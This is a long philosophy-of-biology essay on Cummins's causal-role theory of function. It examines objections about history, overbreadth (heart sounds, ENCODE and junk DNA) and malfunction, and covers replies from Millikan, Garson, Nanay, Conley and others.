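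Millikan, who rejects the second premise, compares a heart like Swampman's to fool's gold, because it has enough marks of a purpose to deceive even experts. She also denies that imaginary cases can refute a theoretical definition. We can imagine a world where the rivers contain something that looks like water but is not H₂O, but chemists do not revise their definition of water as a result. Amundson and Lauder agree that such stories carry no weight, and remark that a real instant lion would have baffled Darwin.

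Garson goes further in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, accepting that an accidental double such as Swampman would have a heart that pumps, but denying that it would have a *mechanism* for pumping, since biological mechanisms also depend on history. If Garson is right, Craver's proposal to restrict causal-role functions to mechanisms would bring history back into the account. This result is awkward because a cardiologist could treat Swampman from an ordinary textbook. The explanation of how his heart moves his blood would be the same as for anyone else, whether or not we call it a mechanism.

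A less fanciful case gives the argument more force. Suppose a flour beetle is born with a mutation that protects it from a pesticide. Selection has not yet had a chance to favor the mutated gene. Garson regards the benefit at this stage as a lucky accident, while Boorse and others think a new trait has a function as soon as it starts to help. On the causal-role account, the gene already has a function relative to an analysis of how the beetle survives the pesticide. New mutations do occur, so the case is realistic, but people who disagree about whether helping is enough for having a function will also disagree about the beetle.

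### Whether the past explains present workings

Another argument does not rely on intuitions about strange cases. How a system works now depends on its present parts, their organization and their surroundings. The past can make a difference only through its effects on these, so once we have described them, the system's history adds nothing to the explanation of how it works. Since functional analysis is supposed to provide that explanation, the functions it cites should be defined without reference to history.

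Cummins adds that evolutionary explanations themselves rely on functions of this kind. In 1975 he described fibers that coordinate the beating of cilia, the many small hairs that certain single-celled organisms use to swim. A biologist might mention the fibers to explain how the cilia keep time, or to explain how the organism survives, since coordinated cilia let it swim efficiently. The second explanation depends on the first, because we cannot say how the fibers help the organism survive until we know what they enable it to do.

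Cummins uses the example of pigeons to argue that we can explain how a part works without considering its history. Suppose that pigeons had plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, so that flying only wasted energy. Cummins says that enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, and that anatomists would still want to know how the wings did it. McClamrock objects that this only rules out defining function by *present* contributions to survival. Flying helped the pigeons' ancestors survive, so enabling flight is also a function of the wings on a historical account. McClamrock is right about the wings' function, but anatomists can still explain how pigeons fly without asking what flying did for earlier pigeons.

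Anatomists also study capacities that animals never use and that selection therefore cannot have favored. Amundson and Lauder cite the biologists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who suggested testing a muscle at 40 percent of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10 percent during the animal's life. Such capacities matter to evolution because a later species may use them.

Neander answered the argument in a 2017 paper, *Functional Analysis and the Species Design*. She granted that having been selected for something does not make a part work. But physiologists usually describe how the human heart or visual system works when every part does what it is supposed to do, rather than explain one particular body, and nobody's body matches the description in every detail. This simplification is useful because bodies vary and go wrong in far too many ways for a textbook to describe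 them all. A doctor who knows how the valves of a normal heart keep blood moving in one direction can work out what will follow when a patient's valve leaks. On Neander's view, normal functions guide the explanation by determining which system the physiologist describes, and can do so even if they are selected-effect functions with no causal power of their own.

Neander's reply shows that an explanation of how a system works now can use a norm, but it does not yet show that the norm has to come from selection. A physiologist might instead describe what is typical of healthy adults, or build an idealized model that fits most patients well enough. Neander also thought that physiologists use a second, minimal notion of function, on which a part's function is simply something it does. The most difficult part of her argument for Cummins is therefore the claim that physiology needs the idea of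 what a part is *supposed* to do.

### Two notions or one

Many philosophers think both sides are partly right. On this pluralist view, which Godfrey-Smith defended in 1993, selected-effect functions and causal-role functions answer different questions, and the answers can differ greatly. For example, explaining how a dragonfly stays in the air requires describing how its wings push against the air, but explaining why insects have wings at all may involve body temperature. Allen and Bekoff (1994), a philosopher and a biologist who studies animal behavior, had earlier left the tension between the two notions unresolved but came to believe that both have a role in biology.

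Millikan allows for both accounts by distinguishing a thing's function from what it functions *as*. A rock can function as a paperweight without having that as its purpose. On this reading, Cummins's definition is a good account of "functions as", and the two accounts don't conflict. Pluralists think that "function" is rather like "jade", a single name for what turned out to be two chemically different minerals. Millikan also mentions jade, but thinks that the functions of organs, tools, words and customs have more in common than the two minerals do.

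Garson objects that pluralists cannot divide functions neatly into historical and ahistorical ones, because causal-role theorists need history to make sense of malfunction. This is a problem for followers of Cummins who want to add malfunction to his definition, but not for the original definition, which does not try to account for it. Conley (2025) replies in *Functions and History* that Garson misinterprets the ahistorical accounts, partly because of unexamined assumptions about what a definition of function should do.

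McClamrock proposes to combine the two notions. He agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do now. But he suggests that something a part does should count as its function only if the part can do it now partly because it, or past parts of the same type, did it. This excludes many side effects. For example, adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but obesity was probably not a major killer while humans were evolving, so removing fat is not a function of adrenalin.

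McClamrock's condition has to cover objects that people find and put to use. Cummins had given the example of a hollow that a glacier made in a stone and that now holds holy water. McClamrock replies that the hollow's usefulness explains its place in the ritual, though not its shape. He compares it to the screw that adjusts the idle speed of his car's engine. The car's designers put the screw there for that purpose, but the screw's manufacturer had already decided how many threads it would have.

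A strict supporter of Cummins can accept everything McClamrock says about how hearts and screws came to be where they are and still see no reason to include that history in the definition of function. Requiring such a history would also deny a function to things that have only just become useful. When someone first told the time by Cummins's accidental sundial, the stone's usefulness had not yet caused anything, so the stone would have had no function, although it worked as well as it ever would. The mutated gene in the first resistant beetle would also have had no function.

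The strict supporter may also reject the half of the pluralist settlement that keeps a selected-effect sense of "function". If Cummins is right about neo-teleology, traits spread because they perform some function better than their rivals do, and it is misleading to say that they are there because of their functions. Biologists already have a word, "adaptation", for traits that selection favored for their effects. Amundson and Lauder, who are pluralists, remark that if a law banned the selected-effect sense of "function", biologists could use the historical concept of adaptation instead.

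## Whether the definition admits too many functions

Wright's formula excludes the heart's thumping by requiring that a thing be there because of its function. Cummins's definition has no such clause, and many critics think that it counts far too many things as functions. Garson (2016), in *Functions and Causal Roles*, calls this the problem of overbreadth and distinguishes two versions of it. The definition seems to give functions to traits that have none, and also to traits that are part of a disease or defect. The argument behind both runs as follows:

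1. Every effect of a part contributes to some capacity of a system that contains it.
2. On Cummins's definition, whatever a part contributes to a capacity of its containing system is a function of that part.
3. Therefore every effect of a part is one of its functions.

The objection that Cummins's definition admits too many functions starts from a premise close to one he used himself against Hempel and Nagel. He wrote that any effect of a part will help the larger system to do something or to stay in some condition. The heart's beating, for instance, prevents silence in the circulatory system, and having an appendix makes appendicitis possible. A theory that defines functions as contributions to the whole therefore needs a criterion for which contributions count.

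The objection's second premise is not quite fair to Cummins. On his account a function is always relative to an analysis, so at most every effect would be a function relative to some analysis. The analysis also has to explain the system's capacity "appropriately and adequately", so the objection depends on how many analyses the word "appropriately" can exclude.

### Four test cases

Heart sounds are the oldest case. Cummins wrote out an analysis, presumably true, that would make producing them a function of the heart. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these make up a "circulatory noise". The heartbeat makes this noise throb, and the noise can speed up or slow down because the heart rate can vary.

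The philosopher Paul Griffiths added a case in 1993, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to call this the dirt's function.

Millikan gives the example of rain clouds, which she says have no purpose. On Cummins's definition, making rain is arguably their function in the water cycle, because the rain fills streams and keeps the soil moist enough for plants to grow. Philosophers often retell the example with a farmer's crops in place of wild plants.

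Biologists do ascribe functions to the parts of tumors. *Standard aberration* (Goldwasser 2023) discusses a 2012 study of melanoma, a skin cancer, by Héctor Peinado and colleagues. Melanomas release tiny membrane-wrapped packages, which carry a protein called Met through the blood to immature cells in the bone marrow. Those cells then travel to distant organs, where they cause inflammation, make blood vessels leak and help new vessels grow, which prepares the organs for the cancer to spread to them. The researchers compared patients at early and late stages of the disease, and studied mice whose tumors released fewer packages, none, or packages without Met. When they disrupted the packages, the tumors grew and spread less. They described their work as exploring the packages' function, although nobody thinks that a melanoma has a purpose.

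Most critics would welcome a restriction that excluded the thumping, the dirt and the clouds, but if it also excluded the melanoma's packages, the definition would conflict with how cancer biologists talk. Some philosophers accept that consequence. According to Goldwasser, Boorse holds that cancers have no functional parts, even below the level of the cell.

### Filtering by interest

Cummins relied on his measures of how interesting an analysis is, which favor analyses that use simple capacities and a lot of organization to explain a sophisticated capacity of a different type. The analysis of circulatory noise scores poorly because it explains a sound by other sounds and needs little organization to combine them. The analysis of the dirt in the pipe also scores poorly, because the dirt's capacity to block liquid in one direction is almost exactly what we wanted to explain about the pipe.

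However, a plumber's valve in the same place would get the same low score as the dirt, because it does the same thing. Critics who care about history will see this as a failure, since the valve, unlike the dirt, was put there to control the flow. But on an ahistorical account, the two should score the same.

Both scores rise if we look at a larger system. Suppose the pipe runs from a well to a tank on the roof of a house, and a pump fills the tank for an hour each morning. The valve stops the water from running back into the well for the other 23 hours. To explain how the house has water all day, we have to mention the pump, the tank and the valve, none of which could supply it alone. If a piece of dirt holds the water back instead of a valve, we have to mention the dirt, because the water would run back into the well if someone cleaned the pipe.

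Heart sounds can also have a role in a better analysis. In 1966 Harry Frankfurt and Brian Poole pointed out that these sounds contribute to health because doctors use them in diagnosis. An explanation of how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a leaking heart valve has to mention the sounds. Cummins grants that producing a throbbing sound may be a function of the heart relative to *some* analysis, and denies only that the dull analysis of circulatory noise gives us a reason to say so.

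The measures count against the thumping and the dirt in their original settings, but hardly at all against the clouds. Water evaporates from the sea, wind carries the vapor inland, the air cools, droplets form and grow, and rain falls. None of these steps is much like keeping a field moist, and they have to happen in roughly that order. The melanoma's packages meet the measures even better. The measures also come in degrees, so Cummins has to give up a sharp line between functions and other effects.

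### Restricting the kind of system

In 2001 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies proposed a firmer restriction. On his view, a part has a function only in a hierarchically organized system, one whose capacities result from how its lower levels are organized. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the heartbeat, which makes the breastbone vibrate. The vibration contributes nothing to any larger capacity of the circulatory system or the animal, so producing it is not a function. The same reasoning would exclude the heart's thumping. Davies's restriction also seems to exclude the dirt, since a pipe with something stuck in it has few, if any, levels of organization.

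Hierarchy alone does not exclude the breastbone example, though. If the chest's vibration is the capacity to be explained, the explanation has several levels. The chest vibrates because the heart moves against it, the heart moves because its chambers contract, and the chambers contract because their muscle cells shorten. To exclude the vibration, Davies has to say that it is not the sort of capacity that counts. The water cycle might also pass the test, since storms consist of clouds and clouds consist of droplets that form around specks of dust. Tumors certainly pass, but a wedge that holds a door open may fail, even though it has an obvious function.

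Craver's proposal to restrict the definition to mechanisms would exclude some examples but not others. It could exclude the loudness of the circulatory noise as a mere aggregate, like the volume of gin in a glass, because it is roughly the sum of the loudness of the parts. It would not exclude the dirt in the pipe, because the dirt has to be in the right place and the right way around. If it were turned around, it would block the flow in the other direction. The pipe and the dirt therefore count as a mechanism, and so does the water cycle.

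The restriction is more useful as a guide to what biologists must show before they assign a role. In a later chapter, in a 2013 collection edited by Huneman, Craver lists the six textbook criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter, which is a substance that carries signals between nerve cells:

- The sending cell makes the chemical.
- The ending of that cell contains it.
- The ending releases enough of it when the cell fires.
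- Applying the chemical artificially has the same effect on the receiving cell.
- Something removes the chemical afterward.
- Drugs known to imitate or block that transmitter imitate or block the effect.

Some accepted neurotransmitters fail one or more of these tests. But a chemical that merely affects nerve cells would not come close to passing them, and none of the tests involves evolution.

### The investigator's choice

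Craver's chapter also defends the view that functions depend on the investigator's perspective. Scientists trace the contributions of parts upward until they reach something they want to explain, and different scientists stop in different places. One of Craver's examples is the NMDA receptor, a channel that lets calcium into a nerve cell when the cell is already active and receives a signal from another. This helps strengthen connections between nerve cells, which many neuroscientists think is part of how animals remember their way around. Researchers have also proposed roles for the receptor in chronic pain, Huntington's disease and programmed cell death.

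On this view, functions are "imposed from without by creatures seeking to understand" how something works. But whether a part affects the behavior scientists want to explain is still an empirical question.

The definition excludes none of the test cases in principle. If somebody wants to explain the circulatory noise, the heart has the function of making noise. Weber (2026) reports in *Causal Role Theories* that many critics of Cummins object to this implication. Craver's view works best for tumors. An oncogene is a gene that can help make a cell cancerous, and biologists name it for that role, although the gene has probably survived despite it. Similarly, an engineer might search the brain for signals that could control a robotic arm, even if evolution never favored those signals for such a use.

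The drawback of Craver's account is that functions no longer exist independently of people's interests. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that this drawback is more serious than Craver admits. Scientists use functions to decide what belongs to a mechanism, so if functions depend on perspective, the levels of a mechanism do too, and Craver cannot treat those levels as simply real. This conclusion is hard for him to reject because he accepts that the world does not come already divided into mechanisms.

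Functions may depend less on perspective than they first appear to. The philosopher John Searle argued that functions exist only because we value life and survival. Weber's reply, *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, treats a function as a relation between a part, an activity, a type of system and a goal state, such as survival. Once we specify the goal state, whether the heart's pumping contributes to it is a matter of fact, even for someone who doesn't care whether animals survive.

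### Bringing some history back

In *Neo-functional Analysis: Phylogenetical Restrictions on Causal Role Functions* (2007), Predrag Šustar keeps Cummins's style of analysis but adds limits based on phylogeny, the evolutionary relationships among species. These limits easily exclude dirt and clouds, which do not belong to any species.

Heart sounds are harder to exclude, because hearts have made them through a long succession of species. Descent alone therefore does not distinguish making sounds from pumping blood. We could also require that the effect helped the ancestors that had it, but this would bring the definition close to a selected-effect account. The melanoma's packages might then no longer count as having a function, because a melanoma normally dies with its patient and so does not inherit its way of spreading from earlier melanomas. The account would also no longer be ahistorical,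 and would have the familiar trouble with Swampman's heart and with mutations that have only just become useful.

Goldwasser's own proposal relies less on history. An activity is a part's normal function, something the part is supposed to do, only if it helps maintain the whole system and thereby keeps parts of that type present. Including the activity must also improve some scientific models of how such systems maintain themselves. The heart's pumping qualifies because it delivers the oxygen that keeps the heart alive. The thumping does not help maintain the animal and the dirt does not help maintain the pipe, so neither qualifies. The melanoma's packages qualify because they help the cancer grow and so produce more packages.

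Clouds are a borderline case. Rain wets the ground, and some of that water evaporates and forms new clouds. However, Goldwasser requires a self-maintaining system to have distinct working units at several levels, and it is doubtful whether the water cycle has them. Of all the restrictions, this one comes closest to the verdicts that critics and cancer biologists want. But it could not replace Cummins's definition in general, because a thermostat does not build or repair its own parts. Goldwasser accepts that biology needs more than one notion of function and offers this as an account of only one.

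### Accepting the extra functions

Supporters of Cummins can also accept that the definition admits many functions and deny that this is a problem. Millikan agrees that clouds *function as* producers of rain in the water cycle, and objects only to the conclusion that rain is what clouds are for. Weber has argued that the world contains many more functions than anyone bothers to mention. On this view, odd statements about functions are unfamiliar and useless but not false.

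Cummins thinks statements like "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sound false because we lack a familiar explanation to go with them. People don't normally cite the heart's noise to explain anything about the circulatory system, so the statement sounds wrong by itself. It would not sound odd in a psychological study of how the sound of a heartbeat affects people.

This is a reasonable position, and it excludes none of the four cases. But it gives up one thing philosophers wanted from an account of function, a way to separate functions from lucky effects. We can still call an effect lucky, but only by referring to its history. We also learn very little from the statement "this part has a function" until we know which capacity the speaker has in mind. People can usually work that out in ordinary conversation, but the ambiguity becomes a serious problem when scientists count functions.

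### The dispute over ENCODE

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a large project that maps biochemical activity across the human genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012) reported biochemical functions for about 80 percent of the genome. Many biologists had thought that most of our DNA was "junk", with no function. In *Function Pluralism in Biology*, Davini describes the case as a canonical example in the philosophical literature on functions.

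The ENCODE project studied 147 types of cell. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if the stretch encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or had a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it or a particular structure in the material that packages DNA. One such event in one type of cell was enough. By this criterion, 80.4 percent of the genome was functional. Much of that was DNA that cells copied into RNA, which made up about 62 percent of the genome. The total fell to 8.5 percent when the researchers counted only the short sequences that regulatory proteins recognize and the "footprints" that bound proteins leave on DNA.

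Dan Graur and colleagues replied in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). They estimated that natural selection preserves the sequence of less than 10 percent of the genome. If 80 percent is functional, then at least 70 percent must have functions that mutations never harm, which they considered absurd. They blamed the causal-role definition of function. Under that definition, they said, adding 300 grams to a person's weight would be a function of the heart.

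They assume that a function has to be maintained over many generations, but a part can have a causal-role function today and lose it tomorrow. Their argument is still good evidence about important roles. If the exact sequence of most of our DNA mattered to survival, mutations in it would often be harmful, and selection would have left signs of removing them.

In *Is Junk DNA Bunk?* (2013), W. Ford Doolittle compared the genome sizes of different species. Some lungfish have genomes more than ten times the size of ours, while a pufferfish has one about an eighth the size. If researchers repeated the ENCODE project on animals like these and found that the number of "functional elements" rose with genome size, ENCODE's criterion would probably be including many sites that biologists would not normally call functional. That is more likely than lungfish being far more complex than people. Doolittle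 also allowed that DNA might have a structural role that depends on how much of it there is. If the amount of DNA helps determine the size of a cell's nucleus, for example, the DNA has a causal-role function even if its sequence could be almost anything.

Neither reply showed how much activity DNA would have if it had no evolutionary history in the cell. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed measuring this in 2013 by putting random DNA into cells and repeating ENCODE's tests on it. Several groups have since done experiments along these lines:

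- Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023), in *Functional Analysis of a Random-Sequence Chromosome*, studied 18,000 letters of randomly generated DNA in yeast. The yeast copied it into RNA from many starting points, and the amounts of RNA were comparable to those from the yeast's own genes.
- Luthra and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Activity Is the Default DNA State in Eukaryotes*, found that yeast copied more than 99 percent of the letters in DNA that had not evolved there. For human cells they relied on computer predictions, which suggested that random DNA would often have the chemical marks associated with gene regulation.
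- Camellato and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Reversed Sequences Reveal Default Genomic States*, took a human gene and its surroundings, 101,000 letters in all, and wrote the sequence backward. This kept many of its general features but destroyed its genetic information. They put the reversed DNA into yeast and into mouse embryonic stem cells. It was active throughout in yeast, as was the original human version, but in the mouse cells it was silent.

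The yeast results show that a cell can copy DNA into RNA on a large scale with no history of selection for doing so. The mouse result gives reason to doubt that all cells do this equally readily. But it is not enough to defend the 80 percent figure, because it concerns one piece of DNA in one type of cell, whereas ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA if it was active in any of 147 cell types.

The experiments show only that activity is weak evidence of a role. Random DNA could still have a function on the causal-role account, since a random stretch that happened to switch on a gene the cell needed would immediately have that function.

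Graur and colleagues were therefore wrong to blame the causal-role definition. ENCODE's criterion is much weaker than Cummins's. It neither specifies a capacity of the cell or the body nor requires an analysis of how the DNA contributes to it. One could specify the cell's capacity to contain as much RNA as it does, but the analysis would just add up the RNA from each stretch of DNA, and would be about as uninteresting as the analysis of the circulatory noise.

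A better test is to remove some DNA and see what the animal can no longer do. *Megabase Deletions of Gene Deserts Result in Viable Mice* (2004), by Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues, reports such a test. They deleted two long stretches without genes, about 2.3 million letters in total, and bred mice that lacked both copies of one stretch or the other. The mice grew, reproduced and lived as long as their normal littermates, and nearby genes showed only minor changes in activity. The study could have missed small effects or effects that appear only in the wild. But its result is the kind of evidence relevant to a causal-role account, and it does not support the idea that most of the missing DNA was doing something the mice needed.

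## Whether a part can fail at its function

Critics say that Cummins's definition gives functions to clouds and bits of dirt, yet takes them away from broken hearts and broken tools. A can opener may be so badly made that it will not open a can however hard you force it. It is still a can opener, and opening cans is still what it is for. Millikan builds an objection on cases like this, which runs roughly as follows:

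1. A malfunctioning part has a function that it cannot perform.
2. On Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it.
3. Therefore, on Cummins's definition, no part can malfunction.

Most failing hearts still pump, but Conley (2023) points out in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* that we can describe the heart's function more exactly as pumping at a certain efficiency, which a failing heart cannot do. It therefore does not help to reply that a malfunctioning part performs its function badly rather than not at all.

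Millikan thinks the problem is serious because so many words, such as "kidney", "thermometer" and "mating display", group things by function. Any member of such a group can be defective, which is different from being borderline. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. In Millikan's view, a defective thing belongs to its group because it has the right history. Resemblance does not explain its membership, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and a can opener designed on a new principle may still be a can opener even if it looks like no earlier one and does not work.

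### Denying that the broken part has the function

Cummins accepts this conclusion, and other philosophers have defended it. According to Conley, Boorse says that opening cans may be the *typical* or *intended* function of a can opener that cannot open them, but it is not the opener's function without some such qualification. Davies holds that when we call a part defective, we project our own expectations onto it, so malfunction has no place in a scientific explanation.

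This reply keeps the causal-role account wholly ahistorical, but it loses the distinction between a part that fails at its function and a part that lacks that function. Neither a canary with a broken wing nor an ostrich can fly. If having a function requires being able to perform it, we can say that neither bird's wing contributes to flight, but we cannot say, as a vet would, that the canary's is malfunctioning.

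Conley adds that some functions seem to presuppose malfunction. A backup system is supposed to take over when the main system fails, and cells have machinery for repairing damage. A defender of Cummins can redescribe some of these cases. A backup generator starts when the voltage drops, and we can explain how it does so without deciding whether anything is broken. This kind of redescription is less convincing in medicine. When a doctor explains a patient's tiredness on the stairs by saying that the heart is failing, the doctor is not merely saying that it doesn't do something some other hearts do.

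### Taking the norm from other parts

Godfrey-Smith thought that Cummins's framework could allow for malfunction if we compared a part with others of its kind. A heart would then malfunction if it could not do what other hearts do to keep blood circulating. Boorse uses a similar comparison to define disease. He defines a trait's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of a species of the same sex and similar age. On his view, a disease reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

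Neander objected that a defect can become typical. If most people's hearts began to fail, a statistical standard would imply that failing hearts were normal and their owners healthy. Garson gives the real example of ultraviolet radiation damaging frogs and toads. Boorse replied that we should judge what is typical over a longer period, certainly more than "a lifetime or two" and perhaps millennia. This deals with a sudden epidemic, but it makes the standard depend on the past. Garson concludes that causal-role theorists who borrow this standard no longer have an ahistorical account.

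*Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (Garson and Piccinini, 2014) revises Boorse's theory so that it relies less on counting. In their version, a part malfunctions if it cannot perform its function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations. An appropriate rate is one that contributes adequately to survival or to inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. A heart could therefore pump too slowly even if everyone else's did too. But the appropriate situations are the *typical* ones in which the part makes its contribution, so after a sudden change in surroundings we would have to ask how far back to look to decide what is typical, as with the polar bear's fur.

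The philosopher Elselijn Kingma found another difficulty. A stomach may stop digesting food because its owner is running hard or has swallowed poison. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. In a blog post, *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini concedes that the earlier theory could not tell these cases apart, and proposes that the difference lies in trade-offs. The runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently. Poison stops the stomach without freeing resources for anything more urgent. This explanation refers to what the body is doing now, so it still does not depend on history.

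Piccinini has also proposed that a malfunctioning part gets its function from well-functioning parts of the same type. A blocked kidney has the function of filtering blood because other kidneys filter blood. This proposal requires no history of selection, but Conley notes the drawback that the same statement about function explains different things for working and blocked kidneys. A working kidney has its function because of what it contributes, whereas a blocked one has its function because of what other kidneys contribute.

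The proposal also needs a way to decide which parts are of the same type. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that every obvious way fails:

- **By function.** If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, we cannot use the type "heart" to explain why a particular heart has that function.
- **By shape and structure.** Hearts differ greatly between species, and a malformed heart may lack the usual structure.
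- **By common descent.** An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian descend from the same kind of limb, but one is for flying and the other for crawling. If we count only *recent* relatives, we have to decide how recent, and Nanay thinks we can do so only by asking when selection began to favor a different use.

Nanay aims this argument mainly at selected-effect accounts, but it applies to any account that compares a part with others of its type. Sorting parts by descent would also make the type-based reply depend on history. Even if we could sort them another way, an epidemic that stopped every kidney would leave no working kidneys to set the standard, unless we counted past ones.

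### Taking the norm from nearby possibilities

Nanay's solution is to leave types out and ask what would happen if this particular part did something it may not be doing now. He compares possible situations by how close they are to the actual one, meaning how little they differ from it. On his definition, a trait has the function of doing F if there are relatively close situations in which it does F and thereby adds to the organism's inclusive fitness, and these are closer than any in which it does F without adding to it.

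If a stopped heart were pumping, this would help its owner, so pumping is its function and the heart is failing at it. By contrast, we need not say that Nanay's feet have the function of paddling. There may be a possible situation in which he is an Olympic swimmer and paddling fast improves his prospects, but there are closer ones in which he paddles just as fast and it makes no difference. Nanay accepts that the feet of the swimmer Michael Phelps might have a function that other people's feet lack.

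Swampman's heart has the function of pumping on this theory, and Garson agrees that the theory is ahistorical "through and through". But it implies malfunctions where biologists find none. Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg pointed out that most Pacific Islanders cannot digest milk sugar as adults. Digesting it might add to their fitness in some close situation, and if so, the theory implies that their digestion is malfunctioning. Nanay replies that which situations count as close depends on what we are trying to explain. Garson answers with an imaginary geneticist who studies how people might evolve. For her, a situation is close if her genome differs by a single mutation. In one such situation she is resistant to malaria, so relative to her research, her lack of resistance is a malfunction.

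### The same charge against selected effects

Davies argued in 2000 that historical accounts of function cannot account for malfunction, although the ability to do so is supposed to be their great advantage. Selection preserved hearts that could pump at the expense of hearts that could not. If we define the functional type by what selection preserved, its members are hearts with the property that lets them pump. A heart without that property is not a member, so it does not have the function and cannot fail at it.

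Widening the type causes a different problem. When soot darkened the trees in industrial parts of Britain, selection favored dark wings in peppered moths because they hid the moths from the birds that ate them. If the relevant type is "wings of some color", then pale wings also have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark, and we have to call them defective dark wings rather than a competing variant that was selected against.

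The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument does not affect parts that break. A heart that could pump when it formed was a member of the type, and the selected-effect theory does not require it to stay able to pump to remain one. Parts that are defective from birth are harder to account for, so Sullivan-Bissett adds a condition about present structure to the usual one about history. To belong to the type, such a part must descend from parts that selection favored for doing the job, and its structure must be one that we could regard as a reasonable attempt at building such a part.

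Sullivan-Bissett's example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, disrupt the development of the arms and the heart, often leaving a hole in the wall between the heart's left and right sides. Because development has gone only slightly wrong, the result is still a heart, but a malfunctioning one. If development had gone so wrong that it produced a shapeless lump of tissue, the lump would not be a heart. She admits that the boundary between the two cases is vague.

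This is a good answer to Davies, but it means that descent alone does not make a part defective. It also helps explain the advantage of historical accounts. As Conley observes, they can allow for malfunction because they do not require a part to be able to perform its function, and a non-historical account could drop that requirement too.

### Being able under some conditions and not others

Conley's own reply keeps the requirement. He argues that Millikan's objection uses the word "can" without specifying the conditions, and he illustrates the mistake with a curable failing heart, which can pump efficiently with treatment but not without it. If we ignore those conditions, we would conclude that the heart cannot pump efficiently, because it is failing, and also that it can, because doctors can make it do so and nobody can make a thing do what it is not able to do. The idea of curing heart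 failure would then make no sense.

Conley separates three elements of a capacity. The *manifestation* is what the thing does, such as pumping. The *triggering conditions* are the conditions under which it would do this, such as blood arriving and electrical signals reaching the heart. The *basis conditions* are those that must already hold for it to have the capacity, such as the muscle being strong enough for the patient's blood pressure.

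The same condition can count as either a triggering condition or a basis condition. Suppose two rockets each launch at the press of a red button and are identical except that rocket 1 has fuel and rocket 2 has an empty tank. A supervisor asks whether rocket 2 can launch now that the maintenance is finished. An engineer who treats fuel as a triggering condition can truthfully say yes, since someone only has to fill the tank and press the button. Then a supervillain runs in and heads for rocket 2's button. The supervisor, who treats fuel as a basis condition, is relieved that the rocket cannot launch.

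Conley's model of malfunction (he calls it "dysfunction") has three steps:

1. Two capacities belong to the same *equivalence class* if they have the same manifestation and the same conditions overall, counting triggering and basis conditions together.
2. Within a class, one capacity is *lower* than another if its triggering conditions include all of the other's and at least one more.
3. We choose one capacity in the class as the *privileged* one. A part malfunctions if it has the function of φ-ing and its highest capacity to φ is lower than the privileged capacity.

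Both rockets need fuel and a press of the button to launch, so their capacities are in the same class. Rocket 1's only trigger is the button, while rocket 2's triggers are the button and the fuel, so rocket 2's capacity is lower. This means we have to do more to get a malfunctioning part to work.

A failing heart can therefore have the function of pumping efficiently. If the patient's heart needs medication to pump efficiently, then the patient's circulation needs medication to deliver enough oxygen, and the physiologist's ordinary account of circulation explains why. Conley concludes that a functional analysis explains a whole class of related capacities. This fits Cummins's 1975 claim that if the contractile vacuole's function is to expel water, there must be circumstances in which it would do so, since he did not say that those circumstances had to be normal.

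### A corroded contact

In the heating system analyzed earlier, the contact's function is to switch the heater's current on and off. Suppose the contact corrodes, and a film forms on its surfaces that blocks the current even when they touch. Three conditions matter for switching the heater on:

| | Clean contact | Corroded contact |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | the strip lets the contact close; the power supply is on | the strip lets the contact close; the power supply is on; the surfaces are clean |
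| Basis conditions | the surfaces are clean | none of these three |
| Manifestation | current reaches the heater | current reaches the heater |

The two capacities are in the same class, and the corroded contact's is lower because it has an extra trigger. If we choose the clean contact's capacity as the privileged one, the corroded contact is malfunctioning. (We have to go on counting the strip and the power supply as triggers even on a cold day when both conditions already hold. Otherwise the corroded contact's only trigger would be cleaning, neither list would include the other, and we could not rank them.)

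With the heater off and 0°C outside, the room cools from 19°C to about 7°C in five hours. The system can still keep the room between 19 and 21°C, but only after someone cleans the contact. Corrosion on a decorative screw in the thermostat's cover would not affect the room's temperature, so relative to this analysis the screw would not be malfunctioning.

### What chooses the privileged capacity

Conley deliberately leaves open how to choose the privileged capacity. We might base the choice on what is statistically typical, what selection favored, what a designer intended, what people want, or what happens in nearby possible situations, and the basis might vary with context. The earlier replies can therefore be used to fill in the model. A historical theorist could even add a history of selection or design as a condition on having a function, which Conley thinks could help unite the two kinds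 of account.

The choice of privileged capacity can change whether a part counts as defective, even if the part itself stays the same. Suppose the thermostat's manual tells owners to clean the contact at the start of every winter. If the privileged capacity is the one the contact has once it is cleaned, a contact with a summer's worth of film on it is not defective, just as a rocket waiting for fuel is not. Kingma's stomach example raises the same issue. Conley can include "its owner is not exercising hard" among the triggering conditions of the privileged capacity, so that the runner's stomach is not malfunctioning. But the model would also allow "its owner has not swallowed poison" as a condition, and then the poisoned stomach would not be malfunctioning either. Piccinini's trade-offs give a reason to treat the two cases differently, but on Conley's account that reason has to come from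 outside the model.

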